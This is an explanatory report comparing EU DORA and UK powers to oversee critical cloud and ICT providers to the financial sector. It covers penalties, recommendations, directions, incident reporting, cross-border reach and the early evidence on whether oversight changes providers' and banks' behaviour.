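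The ceiling is 1 per cent of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover in the preceding business year, for each day that the refusal continues. Payments can run for at most six months. For a provider with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the calculation is:

- average daily turnover: €100 billion ÷ 365 = about €274 million;
- maximum daily penalty: 1 per cent of €274 million = about €2.7 million;
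- maximum total: €2.7 million × 182 days = about €500 million.

The total is about 0.5 per cent of a year's turnover for a provider of any size, because the daily rate is 1 per cent of daily turnover and the payments last for half a year. The amount may be much lower, since the Lead Overseer must consider how serious and prolonged the failure is, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and how far the provider has cooperated.

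Payments stop once the provider complies, and a company that hands over the documents within the 30 days owes no penalty. The money goes into the EU's general budget. The Lead Overseer must publish each penalty unless doing so would seriously jeopardise financial markets or cause disproportionate damage.

These payments should be enough to enforce ordinary requests, because finding a document or admitting an inspector rarely costs anything like €2.7 million a day. The incentive to comply is weaker if disclosing the document could cost the provider more than half a per cent of its turnover, for example by driving away large customers. Article 35 also doesn't specify whether the Lead Overseer could repeat a demand after six months and start a new series of payments.

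A higher ceiling on penalties would make demands for information harder to resist, but it would not force Ledgerline to replace its database. If a separate database cost €50 million and Ledgerline refused to pay for it, the company would face no penalty, whether the ceiling were 1 per cent or 10.

### Acting through the customers

The first sanction for rejecting a recommendation is publicity. If the Lead Overseer finds the provider's explanation insufficient, or receives no reply within 60 days, it must publish the provider's name and the type and nature of the non-compliance. Recommendations are otherwise confidential. The Lead Overseer must limit what it publishes to what is relevant and proportionate, and publish nothing if disclosure could seriously jeopardise financial stability or cause disproportionate damage. These limits could matter a good deal for security flaws, because a notice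 that explained exactly how Ledgerline's two login services could fail together would help attackers as well as customers.

National authorities already have the recommendations and must tell the financial firms concerned about the risks identified in them, so the firms do not have to wait for the notice. Each firm must then take those risks into account when managing its suppliers. A bank that uses Ledgerline could pay for a second way of accessing its accounts, negotiate a contract term that requires the repair, or begin moving to a competitor. Hundreds of banks would have the same information at about the same time, which might give them more bargaining power than any of them had alone.

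If an authority thinks a bank has not dealt with the risk, it warns the bank that it may take a decision within 60 days. As a last resort, it can then order the bank to stop using all or part of the provider's service until the provider has addressed the risk. If necessary, it can also order the bank to end the contract. The ECB decides for the euro area's largest banks, and national authorities decide for most other firms.

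The authorities must first weigh factors including how serious the provider's non-compliance is, how long it has lasted, whether it was deliberate, whether it revealed serious weaknesses in the provider's management, and whether it helped anyone commit a financial crime. They must also consider whether suspension would threaten the bank's ability to keep operating. The bank must have enough time to change its contracts and carry out its exit plan.

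A threat of complete suspension is least credible against the providers the financial system depends on most. The ESAs designate providers partly because customers would struggle to replace them. If supervisors ordered all 601 of Ledgerline's bank customers to stop using it in the same month, they would cause the kind of disruption that DORA aims to prevent, and both Ledgerline and the supervisors know this.

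A partial suspension is a more credible threat. Article 42 covers the "deployment" of a service as well as its use, so an authority could stop banks from moving more accounts to Ledgerline without affecting the accounts already there. Ledgerline would lose new business, but wages would still be paid. The pressure on a hyperscaler would be lower, because financial firms are only some of its customers, but losing new contracts across European banking would still be a commercial problem.

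Such pressure also requires the authorities to act together. If only the Dutch supervisor restricted Ledgerline, the company would lose sales in one country and Dutch banks would bear a cost that their competitors avoided. If a risk could affect a large part of the financial sector and individual warnings have not produced a consistent response, the Lead Overseer can send the authorities a confidential, non-binding opinion on what they should do.

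### Reach over American parent companies

An American hyperscaler may design and run a service for European banks largely from the United States. DORA deals with this partly by barring EU financial firms from using a designated provider from outside the EU unless it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation. The formal restriction again falls on the customers, but a provider that wants to keep them has to set up the subsidiary.

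The ESAs expect the subsidiary to be more than a letterbox company. Their guide says it should have the authority and technical means to obtain information from the rest of the group, and managers senior enough to make commitments on the provider's behalf. It should also have enough knowledgeable staff to deal with the overseers, and offices where an examination team can work.

The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names an EU subsidiary, not the American parent, for each of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. For some other American groups, such as IBM, Bloomberg and the financial software company FIS, it names the parent.

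Soon after the list came out, *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that risk managers at financial firms were unsure how far EU regulators could make foreign technology companies comply. The article noted that the list included some EU subsidiaries but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

The Lead Overseer may inspect premises outside the EU only if it cannot achieve its aims through the provider's EU subsidiary or at premises in the EU. The inspection must be necessary and directly related to services for EU financial firms. The provider must consent, and the foreign country's authority must have been notified and not object. Either the provider or the American authorities could therefore keep EU inspectors out of a data centre in Virginia.

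Even with consent, the team has fewer powers outside the EU than inside it. It can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk. Its powers to seal rooms, summon the provider's representatives and request records of telephone and data traffic do not apply there. The ESAs can make cooperation arrangements with foreign authorities, as they have with UK authorities, but under DORA these create no legal obligations for the EU or its member states.

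The overseers are in a stronger position when they ask for documents. Article 37 lets the Lead Overseer demand "all information that is necessary" for its work, including contracts, internal policies, security audits and incident reports. It makes no exception for documents kept in another country. If Microsoft's Irish company said it could not get a relevant audit held in the United States, the Lead Overseer could treat the answer as incomplete and begin the penalty procedure. The company might contest this in court, particularly if American law prevented it from handing over the audit.

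A provider that refuses an inspection abroad could also face more cautious recommendations. The Lead Overseer must then rely on the facts and documents it has, record what it could not check, and take this into account in its recommendations. National authorities would tell the banks about the resulting risks.

The choice of legal entity may matter most for the size of penalties. Article 35 refers to the turnover of "the critical ICT third-party service provider" and does not mention its group. Read literally, it would cap penalties for a designated subsidiary with a turnover of €10 billion at about €50 million over six months. If the Lead Overseer could instead count a group turnover of €100 billion, the cap would be about €500 million.

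The ESAs' guide suggests that the relevant entity is the group. It states that the ESAs designate group structures, focusing on the parent and the ability to oversee every subsidiary that provides the relevant services. Under the guide, an EU subsidiary is also expected to arrange the payment of penalties with other companies in its group. But this is hard to reconcile with a list that names several subsidiaries. The EBA's *ESAs publish guide on DORA Oversight activities* (2025) also states that the guide is not legally binding, so a court would have to start from the wording of Article 35, which gives a subsidiary a good argument for the smaller figure.

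Naming the American parents would strengthen the overseers' position on penalties, and perhaps on access to documents. It would not let them control how the parents run their systems, because DORA gives them no such power over any provider. EU inspectors can enter SAP's headquarters in Germany without anyone's consent, but SAP can still refuse the overseers' recommendations, just as Microsoft can.

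## What UK regulators can demand and enforce

UK regulators, unlike EU overseers, can order a designated provider to change how it runs its services, but they cannot fine a provider that disobeys. Their strongest sanction is to stop it from serving financial firms, which would also hurt the firms that depend on it.

### Three regulators with the same rules

Three authorities jointly oversee every CTP. The Bank of England's *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (2024) sets out their objectives. The Bank protects financial stability, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) promotes the soundness of the firms it regulates, and the FCA protects consumers and market integrity.

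Each of the three regulators has its own power to make rules, so each issued its own rulebook in November 2024. The rulebooks impose identical duties, and all three apply to every CTP, whichever firms it serves. The law requires the regulators to coordinate, and they have agreed a memorandum on how to do so. When a respondent to their consultation pointed out that none of the three has the final say if they disagree about enforcement, the regulators cited the memorandum.

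The rules state what a provider "must" do. A joint supervisory statement, the Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2024), gives guidance on how the provider "should" comply, and the rules prevail if the two conflict. Some of the most precise deadlines appear only in the guidance.

Most of the duties cover only a provider's "systemic third-party services", meaning services it supplies to financial firms that, if they failed or were disrupted, could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. A hosting service that many banks use to run payments could qualify, but a staff training tool would not. According to the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the joint policy statement accompanying the final rules, a provider should also treat anything that could reasonably affect a systemic service's resilience as within scope. A shared login service therefore counts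 even if no bank buys it separately.

### The six Fundamental Rules

The most general duties are six Fundamental Rules, modelled on the principles that banks already follow. In the version adopted by the PRA (2024), a CTP must:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence;
3. act in a prudent manner;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
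5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. be open and cooperative with each regulator, and disclose anything about itself that the regulator would reasonably expect to know.

Rules 1 to 5 apply only to systemic services, while Rule 6 applies to everything the provider sells to financial firms. The regulators first proposed the wider scope for all six rules. Of those who responded, 23 agreed, but 10 wanted to limit the rules to systemic services. The regulators narrowed the first five because a provider may sell hundreds of services to the financial sector. They kept the wider scope for Rule 6 because narrowing it could have prevented them from learning about risks in time.

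Broad rules can cover failings that nobody anticipated. A provider that ran every required test but ignored the results could still breach the rule on skill, care and diligence. But broad rules can also leave providers unsure what is required of them. One respondent argued that "prudent" was unclear for companies that, unlike banks, have no capital requirements to meet. The regulators kept the word and said providers should interpret it in light of the regime's aim of managing risks to the financial system.

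### The eight operational requirements

More specific duties come from eight Operational Risk and Resilience Requirements, all of which cover systemic services only:

1. Governance: appoint one or more people as the regulators' point of contact, give staff clear responsibilities, and act on the lessons of incidents and tests.
2. Risk management: identify and monitor risks to the service from inside and outside the company.
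3. Supply chain: manage risks from suppliers, and take reasonable steps to make sure that essential ones cooperate and give the regulators relevant information.
4. Technology and cyber resilience: take reasonable steps to keep the underlying technology resilient, and test those measures regularly.
5. Change management: assess, test and approve every change to the service before making it.
6. Mapping: document the people, suppliers, assets and technology behind each service, and how they depend on one another.
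7. Incident management: set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each service, and keep a "playbook" of procedures for responding to incidents.
8. Termination: prepare for an orderly end to the service, including its transfer to another supplier and the return of customers' data.

The supply-chain requirement partly fills a gap in the designation test. The Treasury may be unable to designate a small login firm that sells only to software companies, but if a CTP depends on that firm, the CTP must try to secure its cooperation. If the firm still refuses, the regulators can act only against the CTP, provided it failed to take reasonable steps.

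The change-management requirement addresses failures such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which the regulators cited in their policy statement. They also noted that third-party problems were the leading cause of the operational incidents firms reported to the FCA in 2022–23.

Under the incident-management requirement, each provider chooses its own maximum level of disruption, which should include at least one measure of time according to the guidance. The regulators originally expected this limit to be compatible, where possible, with the limits that banks set for their own important services. They dropped the idea after respondents said that banks' limits vary and that a provider may not know them. Suppose a bank can tolerate a two-hour interruption to payments, but its cloud provider sets a limit of six hours. The provider must tell the bank its limit but doesn't have to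 lower it. The rules do require an "appropriate" limit, so the regulators could still object to six hours.

Two respondents wanted the regulators to be able to hold individual executives at a provider responsible for failures, as they can at banks. The regulators replied that the law behind the banking regime does not cover critical third parties.

### Tests and self-assessments

Providers have up to a year to meet some of the requirements. For the first four cloud companies, whose designations took effect on 13 July 2026, the main dates are:

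| Duty | First deadline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interim self-assessment | 13 October 2026 | Annual self-assessments |
| Map of each systemic service | 13 July 2027 | Regular updates |
| Incident playbook | 13 July 2027 | Continuous upkeep |
| Incident exercise with customers | 13 July 2027 | At least every two years |
| Scenario tests | No separate first deadline | At least yearly, under the guidance |

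In a scenario test, the provider checks whether it could keep a service within its maximum level of disruption after a severe but plausible event, such as the loss of a data centre. The provider can run this test on its own. An incident exercise tests how well the provider communicates with customers and supports them in an emergency, so the provider must involve a representative sample of financial firms. Firms do not have to take part, although the regulators say it is in their own interest. The provider must send the regulators a report afterwards.

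The interim self-assessment goes only to the regulators, who use it to decide what to examine first. The provider must share later self-assessments with the customers of its systemic services, after removing confidential or sensitive material. It must also give those customers its test results.

Much of this evidence comes from the provider itself. One respondent recommended regular independent reviews, arguing that self-assessments would not give providers enough incentive to improve. The regulators decided against routine outside reviews but can order one when they see a need.

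### Reporting a regional cloud failure

Suppose a cloud provider called Norvane is a critical third party and 40 banks run their payments systems in its London region. Norvane has set the maximum tolerable disruption to this service at two hours. At 9.00 one Tuesday, a faulty update to its login software locks the banks out, and their payments stop.

Norvane must report any "CTP operational incident". The term covers events that seriously disrupt a systemic service, and breaches of the provider's own operations that may seriously harm the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of customers' data or other assets. Under the guidance, providers can judge seriousness partly by their own maximum level of disruption. A three-minute fault would probably not qualify, though Norvane should count it in the smaller-incident totals in its self-assessment. Norvane's engineers expect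 this repair to take three hours, so Norvane must report the failure.

The initial report is due "as soon as is practicable". The regulators set no fixed deadline because incidents vary, and they want speed more than detail. At 9.40 Norvane tells the regulators and the 40 banks when it detected the fault, which services and places are affected, what it is doing about it, and when it expects to restore service. It must also give the cause if it knows it. Norvane tells the regulators, but not the banks, which banks are affected and which other authorities it has notified.

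At 11.30 the engineers discover that the backup system uses the same login software, and move the expected recovery time from noon to 18.00. This is a significant change, so Norvane must send an intermediate report. By now the regulators and the Treasury may be coordinating through their Authorities' Response Framework, and the industry has a similar arrangement. Norvane must cooperate with such groups even if it doesn't know exactly how each bank uses its service. When it restores the service at 18.10, it sends another intermediate report, in which it may simply say that the incident is over and when it ended.

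The final report is due within a reasonable time, which the guidance puts at 30 working days. Norvane must explain the root causes as far as it knows them, give a timetable for repairs and assess how likely the incident is to recur. It must also describe improvements that it and, where relevant, its customers could make. The regulators will probably want to know why Norvane's map and scenario tests had not revealed that the backup shared the login software.

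Two objections to these reports were that a provider may not know how an incident has affected each customer, and that DORA doesn't require providers to report directly to the authorities. The regulators answered that they could not respond promptly to an incident if they had to hear about it from banks. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) will also require financial firms to report their own operational incidents from 18 March 2027. Banks can then add to Norvane's account of what broke by explaining which of their customers couldn't make payments.

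### Orders, investigations and sanctions

The regulators can demand any information or documents they reasonably need for their oversight. They can also demand them from people and companies connected with the provider, including other members of its group, so they could ask Microsoft's American parent company about a system that its Irish subsidiary uses to serve British banks.

They can also require a report from an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The Bank of England's *SS7/24* (2024) sets out how the Bank and the PRA use this tool. The provider must help the expert. If the provider appoints the expert, their contract must waive any duty of confidentiality that would keep relevant findings from the regulators. If a regulator appoints the expert, the PRA's rules let it pass the cost on to the provider. The regulators can also carry out formal investigations.

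Section 312N of the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the regulators direct a CTP in writing to do something or to refrain from doing it. For example, Ledgerline, the account-keeping company, has main and backup login services that share a database. EU overseers could recommend that it separate the two services, but Ledgerline could refuse. If it were a CTP, UK regulators could order it to separate them by a set date.

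The sanctions come from sections 312Q and 312R. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), the regulators can:

- censure the provider publicly;
- impose conditions on its services;
- prohibit it from entering into new arrangements with financial firms;
- prohibit it from continuing to serve them.

The regulators confirmed that the Act gives them no power to impose a financial penalty on a CTP, after two respondents raised concerns about this.

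A complete ban, like a full suspension under DORA, is hard to use against an essential provider. Five respondents warned that enforcement, especially prohibition, could harm financial firms and their customers, and the FCA accepted that firms might struggle to find a replacement. A ban on new business is again more practical, and UK regulators could impose it directly on the provider instead of on hundreds of banks.

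The lack of fines matters most for moderate failings. If Norvane repeatedly sent its incident reports late, even a ban on new business might be disproportionate. The regulators could instead censure it publicly or attach conditions to its services. Censure would embarrass Norvane, and banks would have to consider it when choosing a supplier, but a hyperscaler that is hard to leave might lose few customers.

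### How the powers compare with DORA

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates providers | The Treasury, usually on the regulators' advice | The ESAs |
| Who oversees them | Three regulators jointly | One Lead Overseer for each provider |
| Services within reach | Services of any kind to financial firms | ICT services to financial firms |
| Standing duties | Binding rules on resilience | No equivalent rulebook; overseers assess the provider's arrangements |
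| Repair of a particular weakness | Binding direction | Non-binding recommendation |
| Fines | None | Daily penalties for withholding information or obstructing inspectors |
| Limits on a provider's services | Regulators restrict the provider | National authorities restrict its customers |
| Incident reports to the authorities | From the provider and, from March 2027, from financial firms | From financial firms |
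| Presence required of foreign providers | An address for legal documents | A subsidiary |
| Voluntary designation | No | Yes |

The UK regime gives regulators more control over what a provider does, but DORA gives EU overseers a better way to punish a provider that withholds information. They can charge it a daily penalty until it hands over the documents, whereas UK regulators would have to rely on censure or on restrictions that might seem excessive.

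Unlike the ESAs, UK regulators cannot designate a provider themselves; only the Treasury can. A minister who is slow to designate, or who wants to avoid a dispute with a large investor, could leave the regulators with no powers over an important supplier.

The FCA's *Critical Third Parties Instrument 2024* (2024) applies wherever a provider carries out its services, with "no territorial limitation". If a data centre in Virginia supported a British payments system, Norvane would have to include that data centre in its map and tests. But the instrument doesn't give British investigators a right to enter the building in breach of American law, so their practical leverage is the provider's wish to keep its British customers.

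### What providers and financial firms wanted

The regulators received 62 responses to their draft rules. Most supported the aim of the regime, although one saw no evidence that providers needed to become more resilient and doubted the regulators' competence to oversee them. Providers and financial firms often disagreed about the details. Providers wanted to keep their costs down by relying on existing certificates, tests and internal procedures, while financial firms wanted more accountability and information.

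Certificates were a point of disagreement because a provider may already hold one for information security or business continuity. One respondent wanted to replace all eight requirements with a statement that the provider's practices were consistent with two international security standards. The regulators accepted certificates only as partial evidence, since a certificate can confirm that a security control exists without showing how well it works. They also said that some providers did not yet understand how their failures could spread through the financial system.

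The final rules give financial firms the full self-assessment with redactions, instead of only the summary proposed in the draft. Providers had asked for six or twelve months to prepare the first self-assessment. The regulators kept the three-month deadline but agreed not to make providers share this interim version with customers.

Providers won some concessions too. They can adapt their existing incident procedures instead of writing a separate playbook for finance, and they don't have to show the playbook to their customers. The regulators also removed any expectation that providers disclose security flaws they have not yet fixed, after respondents warned that attackers could exploit them. That risk is a sensible reason to leave such flaws out of notices to hundreds of banks, but a weaker reason not to tell regulators, who can keep a secret more easily and may need to know. Regulators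 can still ask for these details under their information powers.

Twelve respondents said the regulators had underestimated the costs, but none supplied an alternative estimate. The regulators put the net benefit to the UK at £5 million to £62 million a year. For comparison, they cited a technology failure at the Royal Bank of Scotland in 2012 that cost an estimated £158 million, and one at TSB in 2018 that cost £387.5 million, both in 2023 prices. These figures show how expensive an outage at a single bank can be, but they help little in estimating how many outages the new rules will prevent.

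Twelve respondents also feared that designation would strengthen the largest providers, because banks might take it as a sign of quality. The rules therefore prohibit a CTP from implying that regulators endorse it or that customers gain an advantage by choosing it over an undesignated company. Five respondents worried instead that compliance costs would put CTPs at a disadvantage.

### Who pays for oversight

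The regulators have not decided who will pay for their work on CTPs. They normally recover the cost of a new regime through fees on the firms they regulate. On 24 November 2026 they opened a discussion, in the FCA's consultation paper CP26/41, on how to recover the cost of this one. According to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026), they want views on the principles for charging, the base on which to calculate fees, the fee model and the method of calculation. Responses are due by 19 January 2027.

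The regulators have also asked CTPs, and other companies that may be designated, how much they earn from systemic services. This suggests that they are considering fees based on that income. Such fees would reflect the business being overseen more closely than fees based on a hyperscaler's total turnover, but each provider would have to separate this income from the rest. Banks may pay part of the fees whatever the formula. Nine respondents to the earlier consultation expected CTPs to pass on their compliance costs, and providers could pass on the fees too.

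### Cooperation with the EU

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle come under both regimes, and respondents urged the regulators to avoid duplication. In January 2026 the three UK regulators signed a memorandum of understanding with the ESAs. According to the FCA, it sets out how they will share information and coordinate supervision and incident response for providers either side has designated.

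Two respondents to the consultation on the draft rules objected to UK regulators asking providers for documents they had already given to foreign authorities. They wanted UK regulators either to ask those authorities instead or to accept strict limits on what they could request from providers. The regulators refused to limit their powers but said they might go directly to the foreign authority where a cooperation agreement allowed it, as the memorandum does.

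Cooperation could also let each side benefit from the other's stronger powers. If EU inspectors found that Norvane's backup depended on its main login service, they could only recommend a repair. If they could share the finding with UK regulators, the regulators could order the repair for the services that British firms use. This would also protect EU banks that used the same system. However, the memorandum does not give either side the other's legal powers, so Norvane could still refuse to make the same repair to a separate system that served only EU banks.

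## What the first years of direct oversight show

By early December 2026, EU overseers had been working with designated providers for about eleven months, and UK regulators had held powers over theirs for less than five. Failures at suppliers cause a large share of the serious disruption in European finance. There is very little evidence so far that oversight has changed how providers run their services, and the published incident figures can't show whether it has.

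### How much disruption suppliers cause

Financial entities in the EU reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025. Failures at third parties caused 29 per cent of them, or about 980, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). An incident is "major" if it badly affects the systems behind a firm's critical or important functions. Most qualified because they took a service down for a long time or affected many clients, trading partners or transactions.

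Firms must notify their supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due within another 72 hours, and a final one, with the root cause, within a month after that. The ESAs counted only incidents with a final report by 5 February 2026, which excluded about 15 per cent of the incidents firms had notified.

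The 29 per cent covers third parties of every kind, including other financial firms and infrastructure operators, so the share that began at the 19 designated providers is probably lower, perhaps much lower. The ESAs did not calculate that share, but they plan to link incident reports with the registers of ICT contracts, which should help them trace failures to particular providers.

One failure can also appear in the figures many times, because each affected firm files its own report. Suppose a login fault at Ledgerline, the account-keeping company, locks 60 small banks out of their accounts for a morning. The ESAs would receive 60 incident reports, the same number as if each bank had its own software and suffered a separate failure. The 29 per cent therefore measures how often a supplier's failure disrupted a financial firm, not how often suppliers failed. A single failure at a widely used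 supplier can raise it sharply that year.

Most incidents did limited damage. Almost 60 per cent affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only 30 incidents affected more than a million transactions. About a third had effects in more than one country, and about 8 per cent in more than ten. The cost figures are much less reliable. Firms reported no cost for almost 40 per cent of incidents, although they should have counted the staff time spent on them, and some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered.

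About 10 per cent of the incidents related to cybersecurity. A third of those were attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working. The ESAs suggest that the low total reflects effective defences, though it could also mean that firms failed to notice some intrusions.

The ESAs examine two events in detail, and neither was a cloud failure. On 27 February 2025, a storage component failed in TARGET Services, the central banks' system for moving money and securities between financial institutions. The main payments service stopped for about ten hours and securities settlement for about eight, and some people received their wages or pensions late. On 28 April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. The big banks' data centres kept running on generators, but many customers lost their internet connections, and card terminals ran out of battery. Direct oversight of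 cloud providers probably would not have prevented either event.

The fourteen-hour AWS outage of October 2025 is more relevant, but it barely shows up in the ESAs' report. The ESAs explain peaks in February, April and May and mention none in October. The outage may have stopped relatively few critical services at EU financial firms. A less likely explanation is that some firms had not finished their final reports by the cut-off, more than three months later.

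Two more outages followed in 2026, at Google Cloud in October and at Microsoft in November. *Evropské banky v zajetí amerických technologií. Pomůže regulace?* (První zprávy, 2026) presents them as signs of how vulnerable European finance can be, but doesn't name any bank that stopped working. Both companies were under direct oversight in the EU and the UK by then. If either outage seriously disrupted a systemic service in the UK, the provider had to report it to the regulators, which AWS did not have to do a year earlier.

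Other estimates of suppliers' share of incidents range from about a fifth to two-thirds, partly because they count different things. Denis Beau of the Banque de France told a supervisors' conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that 60 per cent of the serious incidents reported to French authorities had a direct or indirect link to external providers, according to První zprávy. An indirect link might include a bank's own faulty update that broke its connection to a cloud service, which would not be the provider's failure. BaFin's figure of about two-thirds for Germany covered only payment incidents. The ECB found that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with third-party providers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

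Even a fifth is enough to justify close attention to suppliers, but banks also cause many incidents themselves. Tuominen (2026), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, writes in *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* that changes to IT systems were the root cause of 38 per cent of the major incidents banks reported in 2025. Tuominen links this to the growing number of IT projects at banks and to weaknesses in how they are managed.

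### What the overseers have done

The EU's oversight of the 19 providers has been fully operational since January 2026, according to Tuominen, and the ECB contributes a dedicated team. The overseers plan to examine closely subcontracting and how providers deliver critical services to financial firms.

In March 2026, a speaker from a major cloud provider said early contact with the overseers had been constructive and their guidance clear, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), a summary of a seminar for officials and the financial industry. The provider's priority for the year was to build a working relationship with its examination team and help supervisors understand its technology and controls.

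These accounts describe meetings and preparation, and neither mentions a completed inspection or a recommendation. This is weak evidence of inactivity because recommendations are normally confidential, so outsiders could find it hard to tell a productive first year from an idle one. A staff count would also be hard to interpret, because some members of the joint examination teams may have other work.

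The legal timetable also makes early results unlikely. A complex repair could take up to two years after the months allowed for recommendations and a reply. A weakness that inspectors found in the first half of 2026 might therefore remain until late 2028 without anyone missing a deadline.

The UK is at an earlier stage. By December 2026, the first four providers had reached only their first deadline, for interim self-assessments, and the five companies that the Treasury named in November were further behind. UK regulators can already order a provider to fix any serious problem they find, but they will know much better where to look once the first four have mapped their systemic services, which they must do by July 2027.

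### Whether providers behave differently

Most of the evidence about providers' behaviour comes from the providers themselves. The cloud provider's speaker at the Eurofi seminar said the company had prepared for designation over several years, which made the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary". Cybersecurity and resilience were, by this account, already part of everything from its undersea cables to its data centres. Nathaly Rey of Google Cloud, writing in the same magazine issue as Tuominen, also describes years of preparation, including a dedicated programme and published guidance for customers. (Eurofi doesn't name its speakers, so both accounts may come from the same company.)

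Providers have a reason to say that they were ready. But if they did prepare, comparing their services before and after designation would understate DORA's effect. A provider that repaired its backup system in 2023 because it expected inspectors in 2026 would show no change when the inspectors arrived. Measuring the effect would require knowing what the provider would have done without DORA, and neither statement gives enough detail to judge that.

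The clearest documented change is in contracts, which the speaker's company updated in 2024 to include DORA's terms. But this change is mostly due to indirect oversight, because financial firms need those terms whether or not their supplier is designated as critical.

Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities faced calls in December 2026 to act on big tech's poor patching of known software flaws. The complaint doesn't prove that oversight has failed, since the first cycle had barely finished, but it doesn't support the view that designation quickly changed providers' habits either.

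For the next few years, incident counts will not give a simple answer to whether direct oversight works. The ESAs' report covers 2025, but they designated the first providers only in November of that year, so its figures describe a period almost entirely before direct oversight. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the figures the first incident baseline for the EU financial system. The first year that could show an effect is 2026.

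Even then, the two years may not be comparable. Banks and payment firms have reported major incidents since 2018 under an earlier law, but DORA introduced common requirements for all financial sectors, and firms are still learning to apply them. In 2025, one firm that handles market data applied the criteria differently from others for a long period, which inflated its sector's count. The ESAs expect automatic checks and a new reporting tool to improve the data, but better reporting could raise the count even without more incidents.

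Banks are also becoming more dependent on the cloud, so the number of incidents they report could rise even if providers become more reliable. Cloud services rose from around 4 per cent of banks' IT budgets in 2021 to 17 per cent in 2025, according to Tuominen. If a provider cut its outages by a quarter while the number of banks relying on it doubled, banks would report 50 per cent more incidents.

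Serious outages at any one provider are rare, so luck has a large effect on the annual figures. Suppose a provider averages one serious outage a year and oversight would halve that rate. If outages are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 37 per cent at the original rate and 61 per cent at the halved rate. A year without an outage would therefore be weak evidence that oversight works. Over five years, the provider would average five outages at the original rate and two or three at the halved rate, but even at the original rate it would have about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer.

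Evidence about repairs would be more useful. Inspectors could check, for example, whether Ledgerline had separated its two login services within a year of their recommendation. The ESAs could publish anonymous totals of weaknesses found, recommendations accepted and repairs finished on time. Overseers could also compare recovery times at designated providers with those at similar companies just below the thresholds. Neither the totals nor the comparison would require them to disclose a particular security flaw.

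One industry speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that a major incident would be DORA's decisive test. Such an incident would test whether providers, banks and authorities could work together in an emergency, but it would reveal less about how many failures oversight had already prevented.

### Whether banks relax

Direct oversight could make banks less careful. A bank might decide not to pay for a second copy of its payments system elsewhere because regulators now inspect its cloud provider. Oversight might make the provider fail less often, but if many banks did this, each failure would do more harm.

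Tuominen writes that some banks are behind on these precautions, both in renegotiating contracts with suppliers and in planning how to keep working during a disruption. Complacency could explain the delay, but so could the difficulty of meeting new requirements within a year or so, especially when the contract is with a hyperscaler. To show that oversight caused the delay, researchers would need to find that banks took fewer precautions with designated suppliers than with comparable ones that were not designated.

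Ropes & Gray advises financial firms to compare their suppliers with the published list of critical providers and to prioritize contract and exit safeguards for concentrated providers that are not on it. The advice makes sense for suppliers that no overseer examines. But a firm with a limited budget could follow it by spending less on preparing for a failure of AWS, which is on the list, even though such a failure would still stop the firm's payments.

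The ECB has responded by continuing to check the banks while the overseers examine their suppliers. It is carrying out on-site inspections of how banks manage technology suppliers and plans a targeted review of their dependence on the cloud, according to Libnanews' *Banques : la BCE va examiner leur dépendance au cloud* (2026). The ECB has also recommended that financial institutions map their reliance on cloud and AI suppliers and prepare fallbacks across several providers and regions, according to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*. These checks should limit complacency if supervisors ask to see a fallback working instead of accepting a written plan.

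Denmark's central bank has also examined how the whole financial sector would cope if a central company or system failed. Peter Storgaard, its head of financial stability, writes that a December 2025 analysis recommended a secure vault for essential data on customers' deposits, along with emergency platforms for basic banking. These would let people use payment cards, receive salaries and transfer money even if their bank's main systems were down for a long time. They would help whether the failure began at a designated provider, a small subcontractor or the bank itself, but the sector would have to pay for systems it might never use.

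### Whether designation strengthens the largest providers

Customers may read designation as a mark of quality, which would help companies that already dominate the market. The UK prohibits providers from implying that regulators endorse them, but a provider can still describe designation favourably. The cloud provider's speaker at the Eurofi seminar said that designation recognised the systemic importance of the company's services and offered a chance to strengthen trust. Both statements are defensible, but a customer could easily take them as a recommendation.

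Compliance costs may also favour large companies. A programme costing €10 million a year would take 0.01 per cent of turnover at a provider earning €100 billion, but 10 per cent at one earning €100 million. Most small providers will never come under direct oversight, but these costs would weigh on a specialist that grows important enough to qualify, or on an undesignated company whose bank customers start to demand the tests and documents that a hyperscaler supplies.

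A public list dominated by American cloud companies could also push in the opposite direction, by encouraging governments and banks to support those companies' competitors. An official at the seminar said that work on DORA, including the mapping of critical providers, had clearly exposed Europe's dependence on suppliers outside the EU. A public representative called for European alternatives, partly because the United States could use its companies' systems for sanctions or retaliation.

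Most of the growth in banks' cloud spending up to 2025 happened before designation, so it is weak evidence of which effect is stronger. A better test would be whether, after 2025, designated providers gain financial customers faster than their undesignated rivals do, and whether they gain customers faster in finance than in industries where designation has no legal effect.

### Whether regulators understand the technology

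A financial regulator may have excellent accountants and lawyers but too few people who can examine a hyperscaler's login system. The providers' own remarks partly support this concern. The speaker at the Eurofi seminar wanted to help supervisors understand hyperscale technology well. Rey writes that Google Cloud is helping the oversight team understand the company, and that cloud providers work differently from traditional financial firms.

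Inspectors have to learn some things from the provider, because nobody outside knows its systems as well. The danger is that they also learn from it which risks matter. If Norvane's engineers explain that regional failures are the main threat to its cloud service, the team may spend its time on regional backups and never ask whether all the regions use the same login software.

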